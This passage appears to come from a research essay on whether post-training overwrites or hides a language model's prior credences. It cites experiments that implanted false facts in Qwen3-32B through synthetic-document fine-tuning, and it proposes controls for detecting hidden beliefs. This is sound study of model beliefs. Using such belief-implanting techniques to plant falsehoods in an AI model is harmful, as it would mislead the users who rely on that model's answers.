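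More reasoning also did almost nothing to bring the old beliefs back. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, told it to think critically, and had it reason for up to 1,200 tokens before answering. In one case, the model considered both baking temperatures, acknowledged that 350°F was common advice, and still chose the implanted 450°F. This is some evidence against a hidden true belief that reflection would reveal. But the researchers suggest that current training doesn't encourage models to criticise their own deeply held beliefs, so a hidden belief might survive without appearing in the reasoning.

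In tests, a new belief generalized much better when the model was trained on many different kinds of document than when it was trained on the same number of paraphrases of a single description. Both kinds of training changed the model's direct answers by about the same amount. Post-training on short, confident answers might likewise change the model's direct answers about the bridge without changing its plans and inferences.

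In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, fine-tuning a model on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed its sentiment on directly related questions, but not its behaviour on downstream tasks or loosely related questions. That experiment measured attitudes to social issues, while Slocum and colleagues measured belief in specific facts, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Still, the experiment shows that researchers have to test whether a new answer affects anything else.

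The old credence can also influence the new one without surviving. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability the original model gave to a false answer predicted how well training would implant that answer, accounting for about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures. Similarly, a person already inclined to believe something needs less persuasion, but their earlier doubt doesn't persist once they are persuaded.

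These experiments make it plausible that post-training replaces a credence instead of hiding it, since training can give a model beliefs that pass most tests of ordinary knowledge. But they test whether the model accepts or rejects a claim, not how confident it is, and they start with a post-trained model instead of a pretrained one. One of the robustness tests, which tells the model that it has learned something false, would also need a control before researchers could use it on credences. The instruction hints that the model should be less confident, so a fall from 0.89 to 0.70 might be a response to the hint. Researchers could give the same instruction about propositions whose credences post-training hadn't changed. If those credences also fell, the instruction would be making the model more cautious, not revealing doubt it already had.

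### Controls for a test of a masked credence

Deeb and Roger used held-out facts and a model that had never learned them, but they measured accuracy and did not test whether the information affected the model's reasoning before retraining. Slocum and colleagues tested reasoning extensively but did not try to recover an earlier degree of belief. To show convincingly that post-training had masked a credence of 0.70, an experiment would need to combine four controls:

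- **A comparison with the pretrained model for each proposition.** Researchers should record the pretrained model's credences over many wordings and check whether each one returns to its own old value. The set should include propositions that have the same credence now but had different ones before.
- **Held-out propositions.** Researchers should choose the temperature, prompt or retraining data using one set of propositions and test the result on another. The answers for one set must not make it possible to guess the answers for the other.
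- **A model that never had the credence.** It should receive the same post-training and the same intervention. If it also arrives at 0.70, the intervention or the model's general knowledge is probably producing the figure. Researchers should also check what further training does by itself. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* does this for implanted facts by fine-tuning models on three control datasets that differ in how truthful they are.
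- **Evidence that the state affects inference.** Before any intervention, the 0.70 should guide something that the post-trained model does, such as paying to check the archive or lowering its confidence to 37% after a contrary report. Editing the internal state should change these decisions but not unrelated ones.
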